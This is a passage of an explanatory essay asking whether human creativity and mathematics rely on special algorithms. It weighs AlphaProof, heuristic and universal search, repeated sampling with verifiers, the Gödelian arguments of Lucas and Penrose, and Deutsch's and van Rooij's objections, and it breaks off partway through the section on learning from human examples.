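# Do human creativity and advanced mathematics depend on special algorithms that machines would have to learn?

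## What counts as a special algorithm, and what counts as general search

A contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for secondary-school students, gets four and a half hours for three problems, which is enough time to try a handful of approaches to each. Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof spent days on the problems of the 2024 Olympiad, and for the most difficult ones it generated millions of variants of the problem and learned from them. It proved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the competition, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). The best contestants found equally valid proofs after trying far fewer approaches.

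People prove deep theorems and invent new ideas while examining few possibilities. One explanation is that human thought uses special procedures, which a machine would have to acquire before it could do the same. The rival explanation is that a general learner with enough data, computing power and search can get the same results using different methods. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what the terms mean, so this section starts with definitions.

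### The basic terms

An algorithm is a procedure with steps definite enough for a machine to carry out. Mathematicians often add that it must end and produce the answer it was designed to compute. David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, insisted on this addition in Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He argued that thinking is a computer program but not an algorithm in this strict sense, because someone who sets out to solve a physics problem may come back after a year with a solution, with nothing, or with an argument that no solution exists. Pinker, a psychologist, answered that he had only meant a mechanism, and the two agreed. This looser sense is what matters in the dispute about special algorithms.

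Search means generating candidate steps or solutions and testing them until one succeeds. A proof can start with any of several legal steps, and each leads to a new situation with legal steps of its own. All the possible sequences of steps form the search tree. The tree grows fast. With ten legal steps at every point, there are a million sequences six steps long. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which candidates to try first or drop, and pruning means dropping branches without exploring them. A chess player who never considers giving away the queen for nothing is pruning. The risk is that a dropped branch sometimes contains the only win.

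General search uses little knowledge of the problem and relies on computing power. A special algorithm is a specific method of thinking that gets results general search could not reach with a practical amount of computing. What counts as practical changes as computing gets cheaper, so an algorithm that was once indispensable can become merely convenient.

Search also needs a verifier, something that reliably tells correct candidates from incorrect ones. In mathematics this is usually Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The user applies "tactics", small programs that change the list of assumptions and remaining goals, and Lean's core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof. For example, the classic proof that there is always a prime number larger than n takes n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, adds 1, and looks at the smallest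 prime factor of the result. That prime must be larger than n, because dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. Hubert and colleagues use the introduction of this prime as their example of a single tactic. Lean can confirm that the step is valid, but checking it doesn't show how to think of n! + 1, and the dispute is about where such ideas come from.

AlphaProof is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes mainly from training on data and on its own attempts rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Its neural network first learned to predict text, much as a language model does. It then went through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains that the reward in theorem proving is typically a simple success signal for a completed proof. AlphaProof also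 loses a point for every tactic it applies, so its training favours short proofs. Given an unfinished proof, the network proposes tactics and estimates how much work remains, and a tree search concentrates on the options where those estimates look best.

### One result, several procedures

In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information: what it computes and why, which procedure it follows, and what hardware carries out the procedure. For example, finding a name in a printed directory of a million entries takes up to a million looks if you read from the front. It takes about twenty if you open the book in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. The two procedures give the same answer but have almost nothing in common, and a laptop or a clerk could carry out either one. The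 quick procedure works only because it exploits a fact about the problem, which is that the names are in alphabetical order.

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) made a similar distinction between procedure and hardware a quarter of a century earlier, in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*. They offered a theory of the information processes in problem solving and left the study of neurons to others. They held that a brain and a computer could run the same processes without being similar in structure.

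The dispute here is about the middle level. A proof that passes Lean's check shows what the system achieved, but not the procedure it used. Evidence about the procedure has to come from elsewhere, such as how many candidates the solver examined, which hints helped and which mistakes it made.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who speak of a "unique human algorithm" may mean any of these:

- Only humans have the procedure.
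- No other procedure could do the job.
- Machines must acquire the procedure if they are to match us.

Chess shows that the claim that only humans have the procedure can be true while the other two are false. In 1997 a program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by massive, deep search. As the computer scientist Rich Sutton recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), many computer-chess researchers had built their own programs on human understanding of the game, and they protested that people did not play this way. They were right, and the human way of choosing a move may well have existed in no other system at the time. But the program won with a different procedure, without learning the human one.

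Someone could concede that chess needs no special algorithm and still argue that mathematics does, because chess is small and has fixed rules, while the range of possible next steps in mathematics is open-ended. Machines might also have to copy humans in practice even if another procedure could work in principle, because that procedure might take too much computation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers made this kind of practical claim in *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, where he argued that programs relying on speed and memory had reached an impasse on a certain class of problems, and that it would be essential to return to imitating how people find proofs. A machine that got past the impasse another way would refute his claim. A discovery about the human brain might settle whether the procedure is unique to humans, but it would not refute the claim.

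### Who holds what

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose takes the most radical position, that human mathematical understanding is not computable, so no program could reproduce it on any amount of hardware. If he is right, what mathematicians do is not an algorithm even in the loose sense, so there is no human algorithm for a machine to copy.

Deutsch rejects that but still thinks something large is missing. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to emulate whatever a brain does, so a program with the full range of human thought must be possible. Nobody knows how to write it. He finds it plausible that "just a single idea" stands in the way, and he calls it futile to think of such a program as a machine for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas. On his account, only humans have such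 a program at present, and a machine would need one of the same kind to create new explanations. One of the points listed for his recorded talk, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), is that progress in AI is not progress towards that program. However, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him to imagine a future language model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

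Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon thought that problem solving is heuristic search and needs no special ingredient beyond its ordinary parts. Their evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in elementary symbolic logic. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and then the first 52 theorems of the second chapter in order. It proved 38, about half of them in less than a minute each. The main exhaustive algorithm they had devised as an alternative would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

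The savings came from two simple tricks. The first was to work backwards from the goal. Suppose the program has to derive "r implies (r or r)" from the axiom "p implies (q or p)" by substituting for the variables. Comparing the first symbol of each establishes that r must replace p, so the program doesn't try any other substitution for p. The second trick was to describe each known theorem crudely, for example by how many distinct variables it had. The program attempted substitutions only in theorems whose description matched the goal's, about a tenth of the list.

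Newell and colleagues also looked for human-like behaviour in the program. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when it had all the earlier theorems in memory, but failed when it had only the axioms. When the experimenters added one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. Extra knowledge could also slow the program down. One theorem took 45 minutes with every earlier result available but 15 with just one of them, because the larger memory led to so many dead ends. They argued that insight, which psychologists had contrasted with trial and error, is trial and error in an order that depends on the structure of the problem.

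Newell, Shaw and Simon acknowledged that their comparison of the Logic Theorist with people was qualitative, and they had not yet tested human subjects on the same theorems. They argued instead that the program could do the task and that no rival mechanism except brute force had been specified. That argument was fair in 1958, but it no longer holds because AlphaProof proves much harder theorems with a trained network. The Logic Theorist still shows that ordinary parts can suffice for elementary logic, although, as they acknowledged, it formed no new concepts.

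Newell and Simon still extended the theory to creativity. Their 1959 RAND Corporation report, *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, treated creative thinking as a special kind of problem solving, marked by a new and valuable product, unconventional thinking, strong motivation and persistence, and an initially vague problem that had to be properly stated as part of the work. These conditions describe the task, the result and the effort, not a new mental process. Simon (1973) addressed what looks like the hardest case for the theory, the vague problem. He argued that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones, and that there is no reason to expect ill-structured problems to need unknown kinds of process. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* he made the same case for scientific discovery.

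Newell, Shaw and Simon built the Logic Theorist in the "firm belief" that a practicable program would have to use many of the processes that humans use, so they don't belong with those who rely on brute computing power. They agreed with Deutsch that machines must acquire something humans have, but disagreed with him about whether it was mysterious.

Sutton denies that programmers need to build special algorithms into machines. His argument rests on the falling price of computing. Researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the only ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others. Besides chess, he cites Go, where researchers spent decades using human knowledge to avoid search. Those efforts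 proved "irrelevant, or worse" once programs searched at scale and learned from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, learned networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. He recommends building in only "meta-methods", chiefly search and learning, and letting them find the rest.

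Sutton's argument is compatible with minds having special procedures. He calls the contents of minds irredeemably complex, and objects to people trying to write those contents down by hand. His evidence comes from four fields, each of which had something convenient to learn from or score against, such as a won game or a large set of recordings. Even his vision example keeps a little built-in knowledge, because the networks use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern is worth detecting wherever it appears in the image. He doesn't say how much knowledge of this sort a learner needs before it can learn the rest with more computing power.

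That leaves room for a middle view, in which special procedures exist and general learners acquire them. AlphaProof is a good example. Once fully trained, it solved about 30 per cent of a set of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations (exploratory runs through the search tree) per problem. Earlier versions of the program could not reach that level even with vastly more simulations. Hubert and colleagues take this to mean that the network had learned effective proof strategies. Newell and colleagues had similarly thought that people's strategies came largely from previous experience. If the middle view is right, machines need procedures that narrow the search, but nobody has to write them, and they can differ from the ones people use.

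### What each position predicts

| Position | What it leads one to expect of machines | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought is not computable (Penrose) | Some mathematics that people can see to be true stays beyond every program, whatever its computing power | Programs that keep up with mathematicians across the whole subject, with no region of reliable failure |
| It is a program of an unknown kind (Deutsch) | Trained systems improve at set tasks without creating new explanations, until someone finds the missing idea | A trained system that picks a deep problem, solves it and explains its choice and its route |
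| It is heuristic search with ordinary parts (Newell and colleagues) | Better heuristics bring creative results with no new kind of process, and successful programs work in recognisably human ways | Creative tasks on which better heuristics stop helping, or successful programs that work in nothing like a human way |
| General methods win in the end (Sutton) | The leading systems contain little hand-built knowledge and improve as computing power grows | A lasting plateau that only hand-built human knowledge can break |
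| Special procedures exist and are learnable (the middle view) | Training cuts the amount of search that a given result takes | Systems that advance only by searching more, however long they train |

These predictions overlap, so a single success can show only so much. A machine proof of an open problem would be some evidence against Penrose's view, but no finite list of proofs could refute it, because his claim is about what lies beyond the list. The same proof would not help us choose among the last three positions. For that we need details that announcements often omit: how many candidates the system tried, what its designers built in by hand, and whether training had reduced the search. Different positions could also be right about different parts of mathematical work. Pruning might depend on learned heuristics, while inventing new concepts depends on something nobody has yet described.

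## How much search a good procedure saves

General search usually has to run far more than a hundred times longer than a special procedure to match it. If a hundred times were enough, the choice between them would hardly matter, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

### Twenty steps with ten options each

If a solver needs d steps to reach an answer and has b options at each step, the search tree contains b^d paths. A 20-step proof with 10 options at each step has 10^20 paths, and a computer checking a billion paths a second would take about 3,200 years to try them all.

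Suppose the solver can rule out eight of the ten options at each step. It still can't tell which of the remaining two is right, but only 2^20 paths are left, about a million, and the computer can check them all in a thousandth of a second.

Knowing an intermediate goal also greatly reduces the search. A lemma is a result proved on the way to a theorem. Suppose the solver cannot tell which steps are promising but knows a correct lemma exactly halfway through the proof. It searches 10 steps from the start to the lemma, then 10 more from the lemma to the theorem, and each search covers 10^10 paths. The total is 2 × 10^10 paths instead of 10^20, because the path counts for the two halves are added rather than multiplied. The solver must recognise when it has proved the lemma and keep that half of the proof, which is easy if a checker such as Lean can confirm it.

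| Help available | Paths to check | Time at a billion paths a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^20 | about 3,200 years |
| A correct lemma halfway | 2 × 10^10 | 20 seconds |
| A sense of direction that leaves two options | about a million | a thousandth of a second |
| Four correct lemmas, evenly spaced | 50,000 | 50 millionths of a second |
| A sense of direction and the halfway lemma | about 2,000 | 2 millionths of a second |

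The table assumes that the procedure never prunes the right option. A solver that keeps the right option 95 per cent of the time at each step has only a 36 per cent chance of still having the right path after 20 steps. If it has lost the path, it must go back and prune less.

Wrong guesses about lemmas do less harm. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes a tree with two options per step and a depth of 100, where only one of the 2^100 end points is a solution. Halfway down, 1,000 points are marked, and the solution lies below one of them. A solver that finds all the marked points and then searches below each one visits about 1,001 × 2^51 points at worst, roughly 2 × 10^18 instead of 10^30. The marks therefore cut the work by a factor of more than 500 billion, even though 99.9 per cent of them are misleading.

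Their own algorithm starts a search from every point it visits and divides its effort according to how promising each point looks. They expect that a program could learn these weights from data, but left that for later work. They also proved that in trees like this one, the average effort of any search has to grow with the number of marked points. A solver that marks every point as a possibly useful lemma therefore gains much less.

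Judgement and useful concepts can thus save an exponential amount of computation. Concepts matter because mathematicians often can't state a lemma until somebody has defined the notion it uses. On their own, the falling computing prices that Sutton describes do more for a solver that already prunes well. If computing becomes 1,000 times cheaper, a solver with ten options per step can search for proofs three steps longer on the same budget, while a solver that has narrowed its options to two can search for proofs ten steps longer.

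### Levin's universal search

The formula b^d assumes a fixed number of options at each step, but in mathematics the number isn't fixed. Whoever first used n! + 1 in the proof about primes chose it from infinitely many expressions. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that handles infinitely many options by giving the shortest ones the most time.

Levin's method searches among programs that might produce an answer. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the method as running all programs in parallel and giving a program l bits long a fraction 1/2^l of the time. Whenever a program prints something, a verifier checks it, and the search stops at the first correct answer. Infinitely many programs can share a computer by taking turns. In one simple variant, program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on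 every second step of those remaining, and so on. The order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, and every program eventually gets a turn.

Given the time shares, if a program of l bits would find and check the answer in t steps on its own, the whole search needs at most about 2^l × t steps. For a program that takes 1,000 steps, that is about a billion steps if the program is 20 bits long and two billion if it is 21.

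This lets us calculate how much time prior knowledge saves. A program of 800 bits, the length of about 100 characters of text, multiplies the running time by roughly 10^241. If the solver has kept useful routines from earlier problems and can use them to write the same program in 30 bits, the factor falls to about a billion. Each bit that prior knowledge removes from the program's description halves the running time. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, credit this observation to Ray Solomonoff and prove a general version, in which the logarithm of the best possible speed-up equals the information that past data share with the solution. By this measure, the sense of direction in the 20-step example provides about 46 bits.

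The speed-up is also provably limited by the complexity of the process that produced the data. If a very simple process generates all the problems, a solver can learn little from past problems that would help it solve new ones faster. These results are theorems about the best any solver could do, and they don't establish how close a trained network comes to it.

Universal search makes special procedures unnecessary in principle, at least where a verifier exists. If mathematicians find their proofs by running some program, that program is on Levin's list, and so is any shorter program that works as well. In practice, a search slowed by a factor of 10^241 would never finish. Achille and Soatto also conclude that a solver with unlimited computing could succeed at everything by brute force and learn nothing.

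Levin himself doubts that the factor has to be so large. In his 2021 talk *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, he pointed out that human brains "evolved on jumping in trees, not on writing math articles", yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He suspects that they have an efficient and quite universal guessing algorithm built in. This algorithm would have to express good ideas very compactly, because every wasted bit doubles the search time. He takes people's rough agreement about what is neat and what is cumbersome as a hint that it does, but calls this "just a feeling".

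Acquired knowledge shortens descriptions just as well as anything inborn, so we can't tell from mathematicians' success which of the two is responsible. Levin replied that computers could already search every mathematics paper and still couldn't match human intuition. That argument was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because systems such as AlphaProof now learn from their own attempts at proofs.

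His suspicion concerns an open mathematical question, whether some algorithm for the most general search problems is so good that no other algorithm could be ten times faster on infinitely many cases. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied a related question, whether the slowdown from enumerating programs must grow exponentially with the length of the program. If it grew only as the square of the length, the slowdown for an 800-bit program would be a factor of 640,000.

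The verifier has to be fast as well as reliable, because most programs print nonsense and the search checks all of it. Hutter extended the search so that it doesn't have to check outputs. His version spends a tenth of its time searching all possible proofs for ones that show a program does the required calculation within a stated time. It spends another tenth computing those time limits for the given input, and the remaining 80 per cent running the program with the lowest limit found so far. For large enough inputs, this takes only about five times as long as the fastest program that has such a proof, provided that program's time limit is quick to compute.

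However, the method's start-up time doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof, and Hutter admits that his bounds on it are "tremendous". Someone who multiplies ever larger matrices would in theory eventually save more time than that, but someone who wants a proof of one particular theorem would not. Hutter adds that the method doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, which include much of what people call creative work.

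### Why there can still be a free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems for search. These show that all search methods that never repeat a candidate do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if each of three boxes either holds a prize or doesn't, there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box a searcher opens first holds a prize in four of them. If that box is empty, the other two still have four equally likely arrangements, so the searcher has learned nothing about which one to open next. Every method therefore finds a prize within two looks in six of the eight arrangements. Wolpert also proved that, averaged over all possible patterns, no learner predicts unseen cases better than any other.

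The average gives the same weight to every possible arrangement, and almost all arrangements are patternless. Among all possible lists of a million yes-or-no facts, fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the list itself, because there are too few short descriptions. Mathematics is very unlike a typical list, because a few axioms and rules generate all of it and similar theorems often have similar proofs. The average therefore doesn't show that general methods are hopeless for mathematics, or that mathematicians must have a special one.

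The theorems also assume that a searcher learns about a problem only by opening boxes. A theorem prover can read the statement it has to prove and rule out hopeless steps in advance, as the Logic Theorist did.

A solver can beat blind search only if it has preferences that suit its problems. In a learner, a preference for some explanations over others that fit the same data is called an inductive bias. The bias can come from evolution, a programmer or training, and it can be quite weak. Universal search has little more than a preference for short programs, which is why its running time is multiplied by such an enormous factor.

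### Trying again and again

Many current systems use a simpler search: they generate a complete solution with a language model, check it, and try again if it fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.001, 1,000 attempts give a 63 per cent chance and 3,000 give 95 per cent. When p is small, a 95 per cent chance takes about 3/p attempts, so raising p tenfold cuts the number of attempts needed by about 90 per cent.

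The value of p depends on what generates the guesses. In *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, Ventura and Brown consider the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's fictional library of every possible 410-page book. They roughly estimate that one book in 10^655,980 consists entirely of English words, and fewer still make sense. They conclude that creativity should be a search for short programs that produce finished works, because it can't be a direct search for the works themselves.

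The estimate is fair for a machine that types letters at random. A trained language model easily writes pages of English words because training has changed the odds of each next word. Ventura and Brown accept that such models write coherently but call them a creative dead end because they learn to reproduce the patterns of existing text. That is a separate argument, which the arithmetic of the library doesn't support.

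When p varies from problem to problem, putting the average into the formula is misleading. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.002 and half have p = 0. The average is 0.001, but 1,000 attempts solve only 43 per cent of the problems, not the 63 per cent the formula gives, and no number of attempts solves more than half. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula with an average p gives an upper bound on the share solved. If many of the problems have tiny values of p, the unsolved share can shrink so slowly that each halving takes, say, ten times as many attempts.

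Bay and Yearick also analysed logs of repeated attempts at maths problems by several of Meta's Llama models. They compared how often a single attempt was right, how often at least one attempt was right, and how often the most common answer was right. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems from which the 500 in MATH-500 are selected.

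| Problems and model | Attempts per problem | Single attempt right | At least one right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 77% | 100% | 87% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 27% | 98% | not measured |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 10,000 | 48% | 98% | not measured |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | about 27% | 88% | 45% |

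These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so the percentages are out of date. The gap between the last two columns has a more general cause, which is that a system with a verifier needs only one correct attempt among thousands, while a system without one has to choose among its answers, usually by taking the most common. More attempts then only make it clearer which answer is most common, and on MATH-500 the results of this vote had levelled off by about 64 attempts. When the answer a model gives most often is wrong, extra attempts make that answer more likely to win the vote.

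An unreliable verifier causes a similar problem. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites a finding that verifier errors limit the gains from repeated sampling. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and one in a thousand wrong ones. If a tenth of the attempts are correct, about 99 per cent of the accepted solutions are correct. If only one attempt in 10,000 is correct, the verifier accepts about ten wrong solutions for every right one, and more sampling doesn't improve the ratio. Harder problems therefore need stricter verifiers, which is one reason a system like Lean is so valuable for large-scale search.

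More attempts don't help when p is zero, and in practice it is hard to distinguish zero from very small. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, examined 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-70B at each of 140 competitive programming tasks. Every attempt failed on 87 of the tasks, which suggests that p is below about 3 in 10,000 for each of them. If p is 1 in 100,000, another 300,000 attempts would probably be enough. If p is 1 in 10^20, as it is for the blind solver in the 20-step example, no realistic number of attempts would be enough, and only a better way of choosing steps or a good lemma would help.

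Predicting success at large budgets from small ones is also risky. Singh and Singh examined how precisely 16 attempts per problem can determine the failure rate after 1,000. Across four combinations of model and problem set, the highest failure rate compatible with the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. Testing more problems would not narrow the range, because a problem with a 0.001 chance of success per attempt and one with a 0.00001 chance will both usually fail all 16 attempts. More attempts per problem can narrow it. With 64, the uncertainty for the MATH problems fell to about 3 per cent.

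## Arguments that computation or learning cannot be enough

More attempts and better training help a machine only if it is capable of producing the result. Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas argued that there is some mathematical knowledge no program can attain. David Deutsch argues that new explanations cannot come from data. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from examples would take an impossible amount of computing.

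### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

A formal system consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. For every formal system there is a program that prints its theorems one after another, so a limit on formal systems is also a limit on programs. The logician Kurt Gödel published such a limit in 1931. He gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about arithmetic. For a formal system F, he could then write an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in F". If F proved this sentence, the sentence would be false. So if F proves only truths, it cannot prove this sentence, and the sentence is true.

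Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used this result to argue that minds are not machines, and Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). It has four steps:

1. Suppose that what a mathematician can prove is exactly what some formal system F can prove.
2. She can know that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths.
3. She can therefore see that F's Gödel sentence is true.
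4. F cannot prove that sentence, so she can prove something F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Alan Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of the limits that any particular machine has, and that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all of them. A stronger system can prove statements that a weaker one cannot. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for arithmetic, cannot prove that it is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. Third-order arithmetic can prove that second-order arithmetic is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency either.

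Turing also observed that the theorem doesn't apply to a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, because it covers only consistent systems. Mathematicians make mistakes too, even about axioms. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system that Gottlob Frege had published nine years earlier as a foundation for arithmetic.

Most critics attack the second step. Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that the mathematician can prove only that if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. F can prove this too. To go further than F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) shows that finding out whether a system is consistent can be as hard as solving a major open problem. For example, adding the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic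 as an axiom produces a system that is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true.

Lucas and Penrose could reply that they mean an idealised mathematician, who would eventually settle the Riemann Hypothesis. But their argument works only if she can tell whether any given formal system is consistent, which no program can do. Koellner points out that assuming she has this ability assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

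Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument leaves open the possibility that we are machines but cannot know which ones. Gödel had recognized this in a 1951 lecture, where he claimed to have established only that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could ever settle. He believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he didn't think he could prove it. He allowed that a theorem-proving computer might match mathematical intuition, in which case we would either not know its exact specification or not know that it worked correctly. A trained network could easily be such a machine, because its makers can read every number in it but cannot prove that all its answers are correct.

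Koellner made the dispute precise by writing down axioms for what an idealised mind can prove. These axioms are favourable to Lucas and Penrose. The mind knows every truth of elementary logic, even those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. It draws every consequence of what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows them. These axioms, together with standard ones for arithmetic and truth, imply Gödel's disjunction. However, William Reinhardt proved that one can add the claim "some machine has exactly the mind's mathematical output" without contradiction, so no argument from these axioms can refute it. Timothy Carlson later proved that the mind can even know that it is equivalent to some machine, though it can't know which one.

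In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) Penrose gave a version that doesn't require knowing which machine one is. Suppose I am F. I know that my own reasoning is sound, so I also know that F is sound, and that it remains sound if I add the statement "I am F". I can then see that the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system can't prove that sentence, although it was supposed to contain everything I could work out from the supposition. So I am not F, whichever system F may be.

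David Chalmers replied in 1995 that Penrose's contradiction comes from the premise that I know my own reasoning is sound. If I proved the sentence "I cannot prove this sentence", it would be false, and my reasoning would be unsound. Since I know my reasoning is sound, I conclude that I can't prove the sentence. But that makes the sentence true, so I have just proved it. This contradiction arises whether or not I am a machine, so Penrose can't attribute his to the assumption that I am one.

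Formal versions of the new argument have also run into problems. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found a natural theory of truth and provability in which the argument is invalid and neither half of Gödel's disjunction can be proved or refuted. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but only because of a feature the paper calls pathological. Lucas (2003), in *Satan stultified*, accepted Benacerraf's point that mathematics alone cannot settle the matter and that the argument needs philosophical premises.

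The mathematician Solomon Feferman made a different objection in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), his review of Penrose's book. He argued that mathematicians find proofs through trial and error, insight and inspiration, not by mechanically listing the consequences of axioms. In terms of Marr's levels, F describes what a mathematician can prove but not how she finds the proofs. But this doesn't help Penrose, because programs can use trial and error too, as the Logic Theorist did.

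When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is provable in a formal system. Lucas and Penrose were concerned with truths that such a system cannot prove, and they never denied that a machine could prove what its own axioms imply. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 therefore neither confirm nor refute their argument, however difficult the theorems are. The proofs are relevant only to the broader suspicion that mathematicians need some non-computable insight even for ordinary theorems, and Gödel's theorem doesn't support that suspicion.

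### Deutsch on explanation

Deutsch thinks that a computer could do everything a brain does, so he does not see Gödel's theorem as an obstacle. He takes creativity to be the ability to make new explanations. He agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper that people guess explanations in response to a problem, then criticise and test them, and that nobody can derive an explanation from observations. If machine learning only derives patterns from data, it cannot produce creativity in this sense, however much data it has.

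In the 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", David Deutsch illustrates Popper's premise with calendars. Throughout his early life, he saw thousands of times, without exception, that the year began with "19". He was not surprised when it began with "20", and he expected the next year beginning with "19" to be 17,000 years away, an interval nobody has ever experienced. He relied on an explanation of how calendars work, because extending the pattern would have given the wrong answer.

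The example refutes only a crude kind of induction. A learner that prefers short programs would find that "add one each year" predicts all four digits, while "start with 19" predicts only two. The counting rule also gives 2000 after 1999. Such a learner doesn't have to derive its programs from the data, either. Levin's universal search generates every candidate without looking at any data and uses a test only to reject the failures, so it is a very inefficient form of conjecture and refutation.

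A commenter made a similar point in *Creative blocks*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong. He argued that creativity must use some form of search, and that learning from similar problems makes the search more efficient. He also claimed that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out anything else, which is too strong because the theorem averages over problems without any pattern. But Deutsch still has to answer his main point by explaining what guessing and criticism involve beyond search and testing.

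Deutsch (2019) writes that, by Popper's argument, all thinking entities, biological or artificial, must create explanations "in fundamentally the same way". This is a clear claim that machines need the human algorithm. If "the same way" means only guessing and criticising, programs already do that. Popper's argument doesn't establish anything narrower, because many different procedures can produce guesses and test them.

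He also holds that the ability is all or nothing. The Deep Dish's *Book Review The Beginning of Infinity* traces this to computational universality, the fact that a person with pencil, paper and enough time can run any program a computer can. An ordinary laptop is universal in that sense and explains nothing, so universality can't be what makes people creative. It shows that a mind can in principle reach any explanation it can store and work through, but it doesn't rule out a system that is good at explaining some things and hopeless at others.

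In 2012 Deutsch wrote that work on general intelligence had made no progress in six decades. A critic in another LessWrong post, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, objected that probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, were an important advance. These models count as progress only if the missing ability can be built up gradually, which Deutsch denies.

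It is hard to say what evidence could settle this. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* summarises Deutsch's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no test of behaviour could identify a general intelligence, because an observer can't tell how much of a program's knowledge the program created and how much its makers put in. This worry is even more serious for language models, because their training text contains so many explanations written by people. A correct proof of an open problem partly answers the worry, since nobody had written that proof down before.

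Deutsch has since accepted Altman's quantum-gravity example as convincing evidence, but he still rejects testing for general intelligence the way we test software. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he says that we recognise people as general intelligences by telling their story, and that thinking is mainly a matter of choosing motivations. That adds a requirement to the original argument, because a machine could find a deep new explanation for a problem it was given and still fall short. A mathematician who solves a problem her supervisor chose has clearly been creative, so choosing the problem seems to be a separate ability.

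### A theorem about learning from people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, also accept that thinking may be computation, but they argue that nobody could in practice obtain a human-like system by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. She has to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves like a person.

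The standard for success is very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them would be human-like in a given situation. Choosing at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get more complex. If a situation takes n bits to describe, a margin of 1/n² is enough, so with 100 bits a success rate of 1.01 per cent would do. Her method for producing the program only has to work with a probability that also doesn't shrink too quickly.

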